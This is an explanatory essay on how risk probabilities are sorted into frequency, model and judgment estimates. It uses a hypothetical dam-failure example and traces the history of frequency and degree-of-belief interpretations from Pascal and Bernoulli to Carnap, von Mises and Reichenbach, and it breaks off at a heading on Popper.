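# Frequency, model and judgment: where the three-way division of risk probabilities came from

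## What are the three kinds of risk estimate?

A risk estimate is a number for how likely some harm is over a stated period, such as the chance that a bridge collapses in a given year or that a driver has an accident before the policy runs out. People who work with these estimates often sort them into three kinds, based on how they were made. A frequency estimate comes from counting how often similar events have happened. For a model-based estimate, an analyst sets out the steps that would lead to the event and calculates its probability from them. A judgment-based estimate is a probability that a person states based on what they know, without a full calculation.

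### One dam, three figures

Suppose a town council wants to know the chance that the earth dam above the town, finished in 1915, will fail in the coming year. An analyst starts by looking at the records of similar dams. She counts 2 failures in 10,000 dam-years (one dam standing for one year is one dam-year), which gives a failure rate of 1 in 5,000 a year.

A colleague sets the record aside and asks how this particular dam could fail. The water would have to rise above the level the dam's designers allowed for, and the spillway gate, which releases surplus water, would have to jam. He estimates that such a flood has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening in any year, and that the gate jams 1 in 20 times the operators need it. Multiplying the two gives a 1 in 20,000 chance of failure in any year.

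The council also asks five dam engineers to each read the plans, walk the site and write down a probability. They answer 1 in 1,000, 1 in 5,000, 1 in 10,000, 1 in 20,000 and 1 in 100,000. The median, or middle answer, is 1 in 10,000.

The council now has three point estimates, single numbers with no range attached, and the highest is four times the lowest. Waiting will not show which is right, because the dam has a 98% chance of surviving the next hundred years if the risk is 1 in 5,000 and a 99.5% chance if it is 1 in 20,000. An owner of many dams can learn more by comparing its estimates with the history of all its dams. The US Bureau of Reclamation, a federal agency with dams across the western states, paid for such a comparison, and Tatalovich (1998), in *Comparison of Failure Modes From Risk Assessment and Historical Data*, examined whether the agency's calculated probabilities could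 be calibrated to past results.

The three figures are also not fully separate, because counts depend on judgment. The count of 2 failures in 10,000 dam-years required someone to decide which dams are similar, and real counts require many such decisions. *Uncertainty Analysis for Large Dam Failure Frequencies Based on Historical Data*, by Ferrante, Bensi and Mitman of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, reports 139 failures in 512,745 dam-years at large American dams, or about 2.7 in 10,000. They counted a dam as large if it stood more than 12.2 metres high, a definition they call subjective but necessary. An international commission draws the line at 15 metres, with an exception for lower dams that hold a great deal of water, and the US Army Corps of Engineers has drawn it at 30.5 metres. For their main count, Ferrante and colleagues also assumed that failed dams with no completion date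 on file had failed as soon as they were finished. Leaving those dams out lowers the rate to 1.6 in 10,000.

A reference class is the set of past cases that an analyst treats as similar enough to supply a frequency. Any dam belongs to many reference classes. *Estimated Rates of Failure for Dams in the United States* (Dupuis, de Melo and Rix, 2023) reports 2,694 failures in about 5.6 million dam-years, or roughly 1 in 2,100 a year, and breaks the rate down by type, era and age. The invented dam is made of earth, was built before 1920 and is over a century old. American earth dams have failed at a rate of about 1 in 2,200 a year, dams built before 1920 at about 1 in 830, and dams over a century old at about 1 in 1,600. The counts don't establish which of these rates is right for this dam.

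An analyst can narrow the class to old earth dams of the same era, height and design, but each added condition leaves fewer dams to count. For dams above 250 feet, Ferrante and colleagues found one failure in 12,036 dam-years, so one more would have doubled the rate and one fewer would have reduced it to zero. The analyst also has to decide how far to trust the record. In the figures that Dupuis and colleagues compiled, dams finished since 1990 fail more than seven times as often as dams from the 1950s and 1960s. They attribute the difference largely to better reporting, and they advise readers to treat all their rates as rough orders of magnitude.

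The model also relies on figures from elsewhere. Its 1 in 20 for the gate might come from a log showing that gates of this type jammed 6 times in 120 attempts. The Bureau of Reclamation keeps an inventory of this sort, in which the six gates at Arrowrock Dam, after 101 years in service, count as 606 gate-years. An analyst with no record for whole gates can break the gate down into parts. The Bureau's *Probability of Failure of Mechanical or Electrical Systems on Dam Gates* (2019) does this with fault trees, diagrams that trace a failure back to its causes, here the power supply, the mechanical drive and the controls. Each part then needs its own figure, which can be hard to find. Hobbs and Azavedo, who discuss a study of four gated dams, name the lack of information on how spillway gates perform and fail as one of the main obstacles to quantifying their reliability.

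The flood figure has a similar history. Few rivers have gauge records that go back even two centuries, so a hydrologist who wants to estimate the thousand-year flood has to choose a type of curve, or probability distribution, fit it to a shorter record and read the estimate off its far end. The Joint Committee on Structural Safety (JCSS) drafts model rules for structural design. Its *Annex D* makes the general point that settling which type of distribution is correct takes an unrealistic amount of data, while the calculated result may be very sensitive to the choice.

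Even the multiplication involves a judgment, because the 1 in 20 must be the chance that the gate jams given that the flood has come. TU Delft's textbook chapter *Definition of Risk* treats the failure of a flood defence the same way, multiplying the probability of high water by the probability of a breach when the water is high. A storm that brings the flood may also cut the power to the gate and block the road for the repair crew. If the chance of a jam in those conditions is 1 in 4, the answer becomes 1 in 4,000, which is higher than the frequency estimate. The full probability of failure must be higher still, because the calculation covers only the flood and the jammed gate, and dams also fail through earthquakes and internal erosion.

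The panel's members had seen the record and knew about the gate, so the engineer who wrote 1 in 5,000 may have adopted the frequency, and the one who wrote 1 in 20,000 may have done the colleague's calculation in her head. The council's use of the median was also a choice. The mean of the same five answers is about 1 in 3,700, because the answer of 1 in 1,000 is larger than the other four combined.

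### What a probability means and what it rests on

The three kinds of estimate differ in their grounds, meaning the evidence or reasoning from which someone obtained the number. An interpretation of probability is an account of what the number means, which is a separate question. On one interpretation, "1 in 5,000 a year" describes a long-run frequency, so that if 1,000 dams like this one were watched for 50 years, about 10 would fail. On another, it expresses a degree of belief, which is how confident someone is, or ought to be, that the dam will fail this year.

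Kaplan and Garrick (1981), two specialists in nuclear risk, use a lottery basket in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk* to explain how to put a number on confidence. The basket holds coupons numbered from 1 to 1,000. Anyone about to draw one blindfolded has a certain confidence of getting number 632 or lower, and people can agree to call that much confidence "probability 0.632". A person who then gives a horse a 0.632 probability of winning has told everyone exactly how confident they are, even though the race will take place only once. For the dam, the equivalent is the confidence of drawing the one marked coupon from a basket of 5,000.

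Kaplan and Garrick thought that the two camps in the old dispute over probability were both right but were talking about different ideas. They proposed using "frequency" for the result of repeated trials, real or imagined, and "probability" for degree of belief. But Vrouwenvelder, Beck and colleagues (2025) report in *Interpretation of probability in structural safety* that structural engineers still debate what a failure probability means after more than 50 years of using the term. JCSS describes one purely formal interpretation, in which the number has no meaning outside the design rules, so a code that assumed more scatter in its inputs and permitted correspondingly higher failure probabilities would count as the same code. JCSS adopts the degree-of-belief interpretation instead, partly because engineers want to update the numbers when new data arrive.

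The interpretation of a probability does not determine the grounds for it. An engineer who has never seen the dam, and knows only that similar ones failed twice in 10,000 dam-years, may well adopt 1 in 5,000 as her degree of belief, which then rests on a frequency. Conversely, a claim about a frequency can be a guess, as when a gate fitter guesses that about 50 of 1,000 gates would jam if their operators tried them all tomorrow. Anybody could check that claim by counting. The table gives all the combinations for the dam.

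| Grounds | Meaning: long-run frequency | Meaning: degree of belief |
|---|---|---|
| Past record | Similar dams will go on failing about twice in 10,000 dam-years. | An engineer who knows only the record is as confident of a failure this year as of drawing the one marked coupon out of 5,000. |
| Model | Over a very long run of years in present conditions, the flood and the jammed gate would coincide about once in 20,000 years. | Having checked the calculation, the engineer is as confident of a failure by this route as of drawing one coupon out of 20,000. |
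| Judgment | The panel guesses that dams in this condition fail about once in 10,000 dam-years. | The middle member of the panel is as confident of a failure as of drawing one coupon out of 10,000. |

The word "subjective" mixes up the columns and the rows. Some people use it for any probability that expresses a degree of belief, and others for a number that someone produced without data or calculation. Kaplan (1997), in *The Words of Risk Analysis*, complained that the label had caused enormous confusion. He thought that evidence alone should determine a degree of belief, not temperament or opinion, and he preferred to speak of "evidence-based" probability. He and Garrick had already held that two rational observers with the same total information must arrive at the same figure. But two engineers with the same file on the dam may still choose different reference classes. Kaplan could answer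 that they must then differ in background knowledge, which is part of their evidence. That would preserve the principle, but hardly any two real engineers would have the same total information.

The council can address doubts about an estimate's grounds by paying for a better count or having the gate tested. A gate test won't show whether 1 in 5,000 is "really" a frequency or a degree of belief. Two engineers may never agree on that, but they can still sign the same report.

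### Uncertainty and new evidence

Engineers also divide uncertainty into two types. They attribute aleatory uncertainty to chance variation in the world, for example in whether the great flood comes next year or in 300 years. They attribute epistemic uncertainty to lack of knowledge, for example about whether the gate jams 1 time in 20 or 1 time in 10.

Researchers define aleatory and epistemic uncertainty differently. Li, Valdebenito and colleagues (2026), in *Aleatory and epistemic uncertainty in reliability analysis*, treat aleatory uncertainty as a property of the structure that no amount of data will reduce, and epistemic uncertainty as a property of the observer. Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen (2009), in *Aleatory or epistemic?*, call an uncertainty epistemic if the modeller sees a way to reduce it with more data or a better model, and aleatory if not. By that test, uncertainty about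 whether the gate will jam is aleatory for an analyst who has no access to the hinges, but becomes partly epistemic once a diver can check them for rust. The two kinds can also occur together. In Li and colleagues' example, the wind on a building varies by chance, but the engineer's description of that variation comes from limited data, as it also does for floods.

Kaplan and Garrick combine frequency with degree of confidence by assigning a probability to each possible frequency. An analyst might be 90% confident that the dam's long-run failure rate is below 1 in 2,000 a year, and 50% confident that it is below 1 in 8,000. This gives much more information than a point estimate. If the gate's true rate of jamming could be anywhere from 1 in 100 to 1 in 5, the model's result ranges from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 5,000, even with the flood figure held fixed.

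New evidence can narrow such a range. A prior is a probability before someone takes a piece of evidence into account, and a posterior is the probability afterwards. Bayes' theorem connects them:

P(A given E) = P(A) × P(E given A) / P(E)

Here A is the claim and E is the evidence. The more likely E would be if A were true, the more E raises the probability of A.

In the gate example, the prior of 1 in 20 comes from other gates of the same type. The theorem does not determine how much weight to give that prior, so the analyst has to choose, and here counts it as 20 trials of this gate with one jam. The operators then open the gate 20 times and it jams 3 times. In the simplest version of the calculation, the counts add up to 4 jams in 40 trials, so the posterior is 1 in 10 and the model's figure for the dam doubles to 1 in 10,000. If the analyst had given the prior the weight of 200 trials,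 the posterior would have been about 1 in 17.

Kaplan and Garrick set out the same procedure for a turbine that sometimes shuts down at a power plant. General engineering knowledge and the history of similar plants go into the prior, and the plant's own history serves as the evidence. Ferrante and colleagues did something similar for dams. They chose a prior, which they describe as subjective, that put the yearly failure rate between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000 with 90% probability. After they added the American record for embankment dams, the range in one typical run narrowed to between 1 in 5,000 and about 1 in 3,400. They had picked the prior so that its average agreed with their own count, so the record was used twice, but it covered so many dam-years that the choice of prior made little difference. The choice mattered more for concrete dams, which had less data. Their final figures rest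 on a count of past failures, a mathematical model of how failures arrive over time, and a prior that the three of them chose.

The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) applied a three-way division of this sort to estimates of the chance that artificial intelligence will cause human extinction. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they called the three kinds inductive, deductive and subjective.

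## How did probability come to mean both frequency and degree of belief?

The dispute over what a probability means is much older than the practice of sorting estimates by how people arrived at them. In the 1650s and 1660s, a few writers worked out how to express chance in numbers. People soon used the same numbers for both how often something happens and how confident anyone should be that it will happen.

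### Dice, death records and the Port-Royal Logic

In 1654 the French mathematicians Blaise Pascal and Pierre de Fermat exchanged letters about how to divide the stakes of an unfinished game. Suppose two players have each put in 32 coins, the first to win three rounds takes all 64, and they have to stop when one leads by two rounds to one. If they played one more round, the leader would either win all 64 coins or be tied and entitled to 32. Pascal reasoned that the leader is therefore sure of 32 coins and has an even chance of winning the other 32, so his fair share is 48. Pascal treated the two results of a round as equally possible cases, meaning results that can happen with equal ease, so he needed no record of past games.

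The *Port-Royal Logic* (1662), a textbook by the theologians Antoine Arnauld and Pierre Nicole, applied the word "probability" to something measurable. Its closing pages describe a game in which ten people stake a coin each and one of them takes all ten coins. Each player has nine degrees of probability of losing a coin and one of winning the other nine. Arnauld and Nicole wanted readers to reason about ordinary dangers in the same way, and told people terrified of thunder to consider how rarely it kills anyone.

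In the same year the London merchant John Graunt published his study of the city's death records. London had kept a weekly tally of christenings and burials since 1603, according to Hacking's chapter on political arithmetic, and most subscribers used it only to see whether burials were rising. Graunt used the tallies to make one of the first frequency tables, which estimated how long people live. He estimated that of every 100 children born, 36 die before the age of six and only one reaches 76. The records gave causes of death but not ages, so the table was partly guesswork. Graunt worked out the 36 from the diseases that mostly kill small children and filled in the later ages by a rule of his own.

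### Hacking's thesis and its critics

The philosopher Ian Hacking argued in *The Emergence of Probability* (1975) that the close timing of these works was no coincidence. "The History of Emergences" (2007), a review of the second edition by the historian of science Lorraine Daston, sets out his argument. While other philosophers had wanted to clarify the two meanings of "probability", Hacking wanted to know why people cannot stop conflating them.

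Hacking's answer starts with an older meaning of "probable", which before about 1660 described an opinion that respected authorities approved. Meanwhile physicians and alchemists, who could not prove their claims as a geometer could, relied on signs, such as a symptom that points to a disease. Many of them believed that God had written these signs into nature, so a sign counted as a kind of testimony. But people trusted a sign because it had usually turned out right. On Hacking's account, this joined the two meanings, because a sign gave someone a reason to believe, and the strength of that reason depended on how frequently the sign had been right. He concluded that probability had both meanings from the start, which he dated to the decade around 1660.

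Daniel Garber and Sandy Zabell replied in 1979 that ancient writers on rhetoric and divination already had the idea of one thing being evidence for another. Daston reports that Hacking acknowledged the force of this objection in his 2006 introduction. Ivo Schneider, a historian of mathematics, argues that the Port-Royal authors and Leibniz took a fully developed concept of the probable directly from Greek sources, often quoting them word for word. These objections seriously weaken Hacking's claim that evidence was a new idea. They have less effect on his claim about the double meaning, since Schneider also thinks that nobody connected chance with probability until the seventeenth century.

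Daston points out that even Hacking's critics kept asking his question. She is less convinced by his hope that uncovering the history might cure the confusion. If the ideas available to people have stayed much the same since 1660, as he held, knowing where they came from will not free anyone from them. In *Classical Probability in the Enlightenment* (1988), she explained why mathematicians of the period felt so little need to separate the two meanings. Psychology from John Locke onwards taught that repeated experience strengthens belief, so a sensible person's confidence ought to match the frequencies anyway.

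### Bernoulli's two ways of finding a chance

The Swiss mathematician Jacob Bernoulli gave the first full treatment of both meanings of probability, frequency and degree of belief, in *Ars Conjectandi* (*The Art of Conjecturing*), published in 1713, eight years after his death. He defined probability as a degree of certainty. If three-fifths of the evidence on a claim favours it, the claim has 3/5 of certainty. He thought nothing was uncertain in itself. In his view, a die that leaves the hand at a given height, angle and speed can fall only one way, and tomorrow's weather follows from today's air as surely as an eclipse follows from the motion of the planets. People call the eclipse necessary and the fall of the die luck because astronomers have learned to calculate eclipses, but no one has learned to calculate how a die will fall.

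To measure a degree of certainty, Bernoulli needed to know how many cases favour an event and how many do not. One of the two ways he described, the a priori way, is to count the cases in advance. A die has six faces of the same shape and its weight is even, so there is no reason for one face to come up more readily than another. He admitted that this method hardly ever works outside games of chance, because nobody can list all the diseases that might kill a man or determine how much more easily plague kills than dropsy.

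The a posteriori way is to observe results. Bernoulli imagined 300 people of the same age and build as a man called Titius, of whom 200 died within ten years. An observer could then conclude that there are twice as many cases in which Titius dies within a decade as in which he survives. The observer has to decide who counts as similar to Titius, just as the dam analyst had to choose a reference class. Bernoulli saw at least part of this difficulty. He wrote that age alone may suffice for comparing young men with old men in general, but that a sickly and intemperate Peter of twenty may well die before a healthy Paul of sixty.

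Bernoulli's "a priori" method relied on symmetry, the lack of any difference between the faces of a die that would favour one of them. The term, which the economist Frank Knight later included in his own classification, might suggest a model-based estimate, but Bernoulli's method was not a causal model. Unlike the colleague who traced how the dam could fail, Bernoulli did not ask how a die comes to rest on a six. He thought a complete causal account of the throw would have given the result itself, leaving no probability to calculate.

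Everyone knew that more observations make a conclusion safer. Bernoulli wanted to know whether enough of them could bring an observer as close to certainty as he liked, or whether there was a limit that no number of observations could exceed. He pictured an urn with 3,000 white and 2,000 black pebbles. Someone who does not know the numbers draws a pebble, notes its colour, puts it back and draws again. Bernoulli asked how many draws it takes before the observed share of white pebbles is almost certain to be close to the true share, 3/5.

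Bernoulli defined "close" as between 29/50 and 31/50, or 58% to 62%, and "almost certain" as odds of more than 1,000 to 1 that the observed share would fall inside that range. One can follow his proof by dividing the possible results into strips two percentage points wide, 29 of which lie below 58%. The most likely result is 60%, and the probabilities fall more and more steeply on either side. So if the strip from 58% to 60% is at least 29,000 times as probable as the next one down, it is more than 1,000 times as probable as all 29 together.

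Bernoulli then had to find how many draws would guarantee a factor of 29,000. He showed that with enough draws the factor contains at least 211 multiplications by 21/20 or more, and 21/20 multiplied by itself 211 times comes to more than 29,000. The number of draws that this requires is

211 × 50 + (211 × 30 × 50 − 30 × 50) / 21 = 25,550

The upper side has only 19 strips above 62%, and the same reasoning gives 24,728 draws. Bernoulli used the larger of the two numbers. He needed 31,258 draws for odds of 10,000 to 1 and 36,966 for 100,000 to 1, so each tenfold increase in the odds requires another 5,708 draws.

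He had asked for far more draws than necessary. A calculation using the normal curve, which mathematicians developed later, gives about 6,500. The statistician Karl Pearson called Bernoulli's estimate "crude", as the translator Oscar Sheynin notes in his foreword to Bernoulli's *On the Law of Large Numbers* (2005). But the exact number matters much less than Bernoulli's demonstration that there is no limit.

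Leibniz, who corresponded with Bernoulli about the work, doubted that the urn was a fair comparison, because new diseases keep appearing while the pebbles stay the same. Bernoulli replied that observers would have to make new observations, as they would if somebody changed the contents of the urn. That is reasonable for diseases, where there are thousands of deaths a year to count, but it doesn't much help the owner of a single dam, who has few if any failures to count.

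Bernoulli's argument also had a gap. He started from an urn with known contents and calculated what an observer would probably see. The observer has the opposite problem, because he has seen the draws and wants to know the contents. Drawing 60 white pebbles in 100 draws is about seven and a half times as likely from Bernoulli's urn as from an urn with equal numbers of white and black. But if someone picked the urn at random from a room where 1,000 urns hold equal numbers and only one holds Bernoulli's mixture, the urn is still very probably one of the 1,000. The observer therefore needs a prior probability for each kind of urn as well as the results of the draws. Sheynin's foreword credits the English clergyman Thomas Bayes with seeing that Bernoulli's problem and the observer's were different.

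Bing Sung, another of Bernoulli's translators, separates Bernoulli's view that probabilities are degrees of certainty from his account of how to find them. In the terms used for the dam, Bernoulli had one interpretation of probability and two kinds of grounds.

Bernoulli wrote about judgment at length but did not treat it as a third kind of probability. In one example, three ships leave port and news comes that one has sunk. The number of ships alone gives no reason to pick any of them. But one was old and badly rigged and had an inexperienced captain, so Bernoulli judged it the most likely to have sunk. He put no figure on this. He wanted to turn such arguments into numbers, though, and gave rules for combining them by counting the cases in which each argument holds and the cases in which it proves the point. He turned to observation because he could rarely count those cases.

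### Laplace, Poisson and Cournot

Pierre-Simon Laplace, whose 1812 treatise dominated the subject for a generation, defined probability as the number of favourable cases divided by the number of all cases, provided that the cases are equally possible. He called cases "equally possible" when we are equally undecided about them. This definition makes probability a matter of what people know, and Laplace himself said that it depends partly on our ignorance and partly on our knowledge.

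Laplace was equally willing to work from records. If an event has happened on every one of n occasions, and nothing else is known about it, his rule gives a probability of (n + 1)/(n + 2) that it will happen next time. He applied this to the sunrise. Taking recorded history as 5,000 years, or 1,826,213 days, he put the odds on the sun rising tomorrow at 1,826,214 to 1. He added that the odds are far higher for anyone who understands what governs the days and seasons. The same passage thus contains an estimate from past frequency and a better-informed one from knowledge of the mechanism. He saw no need for two kinds of probability, because both estimates were measures of how strongly people should expect the sunrise.

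Siméon-Denis Poisson gave the two meanings separate names in his 1837 book *Researches into the Probabilities of Judgements in Criminal and Civil Cases*, which Sheynin translated in 2013. He used "chance" for something that belongs to the event itself, whether or not anyone knows it, and "probability" for the reason a person has to expect the event. Sheynin doubts that Poisson kept to this distinction consistently, and remarks that later writers preferred "objective" and "subjective" probability.

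A bent coin shows why the distinction is useful. Suppose the coin has a chance of 0.6 of landing on one side, but nobody knows which. The probability of heads on the first toss is then 1/2, since there is no reason to favour either side, but the chance of heads is either 0.6 or 0.4. The chance that two tosses land the same way is 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4, or 0.52, whichever side the coin favours, compared with 0.5 for a fair coin. Poisson proved that any bias makes repetition more probable, even for someone who does not know its direction.

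Most of the book is about juries, whose judgment Poisson set out to measure. Before 1831 a French jury of twelve could convict by seven votes to five. Poisson used the share of defendants convicted, and the share convicted by that narrowest majority, to calculate that a juror voted correctly slightly less than three times in four. He also calculated that the probability that a defendant deserved conviction was about 0.64 before the trial began. His equations had a second solution that fit the records equally well, in which jurors were right only about one time in four and 36% of defendants deserved conviction. He dismissed it because he considered it unreasonable to suppose that courts are usually unjust, though he thought it might be correct for the tribunals of the French Revolution. His figures therefore rest on court records, a mathematical model of voting and his own judgment about French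 courts. He did not classify the figures by these sources, and it is hard to see how he could have.

Antoine Augustin Cournot, a mathematician and economist, put both "chance" and "probability" in the title of his 1843 book. *Probability and Philosophy of Mathematics in the Work of Cournot* describes him as responding to a looming crisis in the foundations of the subject. He wanted to make the calculus of probability a branch of pure mathematics, and he separated the subjective and objective meanings of probability to establish how far it could be applied. He rejected Laplace's view that probability depends on our ignorance. MacTutor, a history of mathematics archive, explains that Cournot agreed every event has a cause, but thought some chains of causes are independent of each other and that chance events occur when two such chains meet. For example, the wind might blow a tile off a roof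 onto a man who is walking underneath because he is late for work. For Cournot, the accident would be a matter of chance even to someone who knew everything about the tile and the man.

This is closer to a causal model than Bernoulli's die is, because it concerns how an event comes about. By this account, a flood and a gate failure caused by the same storm would not be a chance coincidence.

Cournot's *Exposition of the Theory of Chances and Probabilities*, in Sheynin's 2013 translation, also has a chapter on philosophical probabilities, his term for the confidence that people place in a scientific law because it brings simplicity and order to the facts. Sheynin compares these to expert opinions, which would make them an early version of the judgment-based estimate. The comparison is loose, because a risk analyst who consults an expert wants a number, and Cournot did not believe that anyone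 could express this confidence as a number.

### Carnap's two concepts

By the 1920s, each meaning had its own defenders. The mathematician Richard von Mises and the philosopher Hans Reichenbach built theories on frequency, which led von Mises to deny that a single event has a probability. The economist John Maynard Keynes and the geophysicist Harold Jeffreys held that probability measures how far evidence supports a claim, and that a frequency concept is unnecessary. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap thought each side understood its own concept but was wrong about the other's. In his 1945 paper *The Two Concepts of Probability*, he proposed calling them "probability 1" and "probability 2".

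Probability 1 is degree of confirmation, the support that a body of evidence gives to a hypothesis, and Probability 2 is relative frequency in the long run. The numbered labels never caught on, and in *Statistical and Inductive Probability*, Carnap (1955) used the plainer names "inductive probability" for the first and "statistical probability" for the second. He thought that Bernoulli and Laplace had been writing about inductive probability and that the frequency theorists had switched to a different concept without noticing.

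He explained the difference with a die and three observers. The first knows only that the die is a cube, the second knows that it is loaded but not towards which face, and the third knows that it is loaded towards the one. For the first two observers, the inductive probability of throwing a one is 1/6, because their evidence favours no face. For the third, it is higher. The statistical probability is the same for all three because they are looking at the same die. The second observer would contradict what he knows if he predicted that all six faces would come up equally often.

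Carnap wanted inductive probability to be a matter of logic, determined by the hypothesis and the evidence alone. The old rule of treating cases as equally probable when nothing favours any of them was not enough, because it could lead to contradictions, an objection Carnap raised against Jeffreys. Suppose we know only that the balls in an urn may be blue, red or yellow. If "blue" and "not blue" are equally probable, blue gets 1/2, and red and yellow get 1/4 each. But if we start with "red" and "not red", red gets 1/2 instead of 1/4.

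More careful versions of the rule still leave a choice of starting weights, which logic and the evidence alone do not settle. Suppose four balls are each black or white, and the first three drawn are black, white and black. If all 16 possible sequences of four colours start with equal weight, the probability that the fourth ball is black is 1/2. It would be 1/2 whatever the first three had been, so anyone who reasons this way can never learn from the draws. If instead each possible number of black balls, from none to four, starts with equal weight, and that weight is divided evenly among the sequences that produce it, the probability is 3/5.

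The philosopher David Lewis later said that Carnap was right to distinguish two concepts but had not chosen quite the right two. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Rudolf Carnap* reports that Lewis would have replaced degree of confirmation with credence, the degree to which a person believes something. Credence better describes the figures given by the five engineers at the dam, which record what each engineer believes, whether or not anyone could derive those figures from the evidence.

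But Lewis's change, like Carnap's original scheme, concerns what a probability means. Two of Carnap's examples show that his division has little to do with how a probability is estimated. In one, a physicist examines a new die, finds it perfectly cubic and even in density, and asserts that it has a 1/6 probability of landing on a one. Carnap counts this as a statistical probability, a claim about long-run frequency, although the physicist has never thrown the die. In the other, a juror hears the evidence and says that the defendant is very probably innocent. The juror has calculated nothing, and a modern risk analyst would call this a judgment. Carnap classes it as inductive probability, together with the values he calculated for balls in an urn.

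## Can an event that happens only once have a probability?

Carnap could account for the juror's belief about one defendant because he recognised two concepts of probability. The strictest frequency theorists recognised only one, which describes a long series of similar cases. In their view, it therefore makes no sense to speak of the probability that this defendant is innocent or that this dam will fail in the coming year.

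### The case against single-event probabilities

Their argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. A probability is the value that a relative frequency approaches as a series of similar cases goes on without end.
2. A single event is not a series. It either happens or does not, so it has no such frequency.
3. Therefore a single event has no probability.

The Cambridge logician John Venn defended this view in *The Logic of Chance* (1866). He asked what would make a half-belief correct. Someone who fully believes that a mixture of gases will explode is right if it explodes, but someone who half believes that a penny will land heads cannot be right in the same way, because the penny will not half land heads. Venn would still bet 5 to 1 against an ace on a die thrown only once. His reason was that betting this way would be justified over a long run of throws, not that he felt one-sixth certain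 of an ace.

Richard von Mises made the first premise precise. In *Probability, Statistics and Truth*, first published in 1928, he started from the everyday meaning of "probability" and restricted it to what he called collectives. A collective is an unlimited sequence of similar events in which the frequency of each result approaches a limit. Broad (1937) explains in *Critical Notice* that von Mises also required randomness, meaning that the limit must stay the same in any endless selection made from the sequence without regard to the results. A coin that alternated between heads and tails forever would have a limiting frequency of 1/2 for heads, but it would fail this test because selecting every second toss would give only heads or only tails.

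Von Mises's best-known example is Mr. X, a forty-year-old who belongs to the group of men who took out life insurance before that age, after a full medical examination and at the normal premium. About 11 in 1,000 of this group die in the following year. Yap's *Why Read "Probability, Statistics and Truth" by Richard von Mises Now* recounts that von Mises called it "utter nonsense" to say that Mr. X himself has a probability of 0.011 of dying within the year. The figure belongs to the group, and even detailed knowledge of the man's health would not change this, because he would still be one man.

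Crovelli (2009), in *On the Possibility of Assigning Probabilities to Singular Cases*, objects that casinos quote odds on boxing matches between men who have never fought each other, and would go bankrupt if those odds were not usually accurate. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because a bookmaker builds a margin into the odds and can make money on a fight by balancing the bets on each side, even if the odds are inaccurate. Casinos also take bets on many fights, which Venn would have counted as a series. Crovelli's objection to the first premise is stronger. Von Mises wanted a science based on observation, but he defined probability by an endless sequence, which nobody can observe.

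### Which class does a person belong to?

Mr. X also belongs to other groups with different death rates, such as married men or smokers. Philosophers call the difficulty of choosing between these groups the reference class problem. Venn illustrated it with invented figures for a man he called John Smith, who is thirty, lives in India and has cancer. Within a year, 2 in 100 men aged thirty die, as do 10 in 100 residents of India and 80 in 100 men with cancer. Smith belongs to all three groups, and all three rates can be correct.

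The obvious remedy is to look up the death rate for cancer patients who live in India, but if nobody has compiled it, it cannot be calculated from the other two rates. Suppose there are 1,000 residents and 1,000 patients, and 100 men are in both groups. By Venn's rates, 100 residents and 800 patients die. The 100 men in both groups might all die, along with 700 other patients and no other residents. Or they might all survive, with all the deaths among the other 900 residents and 900 patients. Both cases fit the tables, so the tables are consistent with any death rate from 0 to 100% for men like Smith.

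Most people would say that cancer matters more than an address. Venn agreed about a similar case, but pointed out that this reasoning uses medical knowledge that is in neither table.

When the figures exist, a narrow class is preferable because it allows better predictions. If an event happens in half of all cases, someone who always bets on it wins half the time. But suppose the cases divide into two equal groups, in which the event happens 1/4 and 3/4 of the time. Someone who can tell the groups apart can bet against the event in the first group and on it in the second, and win 3/4 of the bets. A narrower class also has fewer cases, however, as with the dams, and Venn left it to the investigator to decide how narrow the class should be.

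Von Mises thought that narrowing the class would never give a correct probability of death for Mr. X, because the process ends only when he is the sole member. One reader replied in a blog post, *von Mises* (2014), that a definition met by only one real person could still apply to an endless sequence of possible people. The class would then have more than one member, but nobody could count the deaths in it.

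Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale*, argue that statistical tools can efficiently reduce the reference class problem across a large set of predictions but cannot solve it for one individual. Such tools therefore help an insurer with thousands of customers more than they help John Smith.

### Reichenbach's posits

Hans Reichenbach agreed that probability is a frequency, but he wanted to keep applying it to single events. Fetzer (1977), in *Reichenbach, Reference Classes, and Single Case 'Probabilities'*, quotes his view that a statement about the probability of a single case has only a "fictitious meaning", which people transfer to it from the class the case belongs to.

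Reichenbach defended applying a frequency to a single case in *Probability and Induction*, a chapter of his 1938 book *Experience and Prediction*. When a doctor says that a friend with tuberculosis will probably die, the probability is the frequency of death among similar patients. The friend's family still have to decide what to expect. If people always assume the more probable outcome, they will be right more often in the long run than under any other policy. Reichenbach called such an assumption a posit, which is a statement people treat as true for practical purposes without claiming that it is true.

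The frequency in the class becomes the "weight" of the posit, which shows how much to stake on it. If 70% of similar debtors pay, a lender who needs cash today might sell a £100 debt for about £70. The decision also depends on the consequences. Reichenbach would go to the station to meet a friend who had a one-third chance of arriving, because missing him would be much worse than a wasted trip, but would stay at home if the chance were 1 in 100.

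He thought this method could cover history and other events that never recur. For the claim that Caesar visited Britain, the class might be chronicles of the type that report the visit, and the frequency would be how often such chronicles have proved right. For practical decisions, he put all of a person's actions into one long series, from ringing doorbells to waiting for trams, even though the odds vary from one to the next. His rule for Smith's difficulty was to use the narrowest class with reliable statistics, so the weight assigned to a person's case changes with what other people have recorded.

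Atkinson and Peijnenburg (2008), in *Reichenbach's Posits Reposited*, doubt that posits solve the problem of the single case. Any finite record is consistent with any limit, because the limit depends only on the endless part of the sequence that nobody has seen. No record can therefore refute a posit that the limit lies near the observed frequency.

The appeal to the long run also fails when one decision outweighs all the others. The American philosopher Charles Peirce described such a decision in 1878. A man must draw one card from either of two packs. One pack has 25 red cards and one black, and the other has 25 black cards and one red. A red card brings him eternal happiness and a black card everlasting misery. He should obviously choose the mostly red pack, but he will never draw again, so the fact that this choice would succeed more often over many draws gives him no reason to make it.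 Peirce concluded that a person can reason logically about chances only by caring about the interests of an unlimited community. This is an odd explanation of why the man should want the red pack for his own sake.

### Popper's propensities

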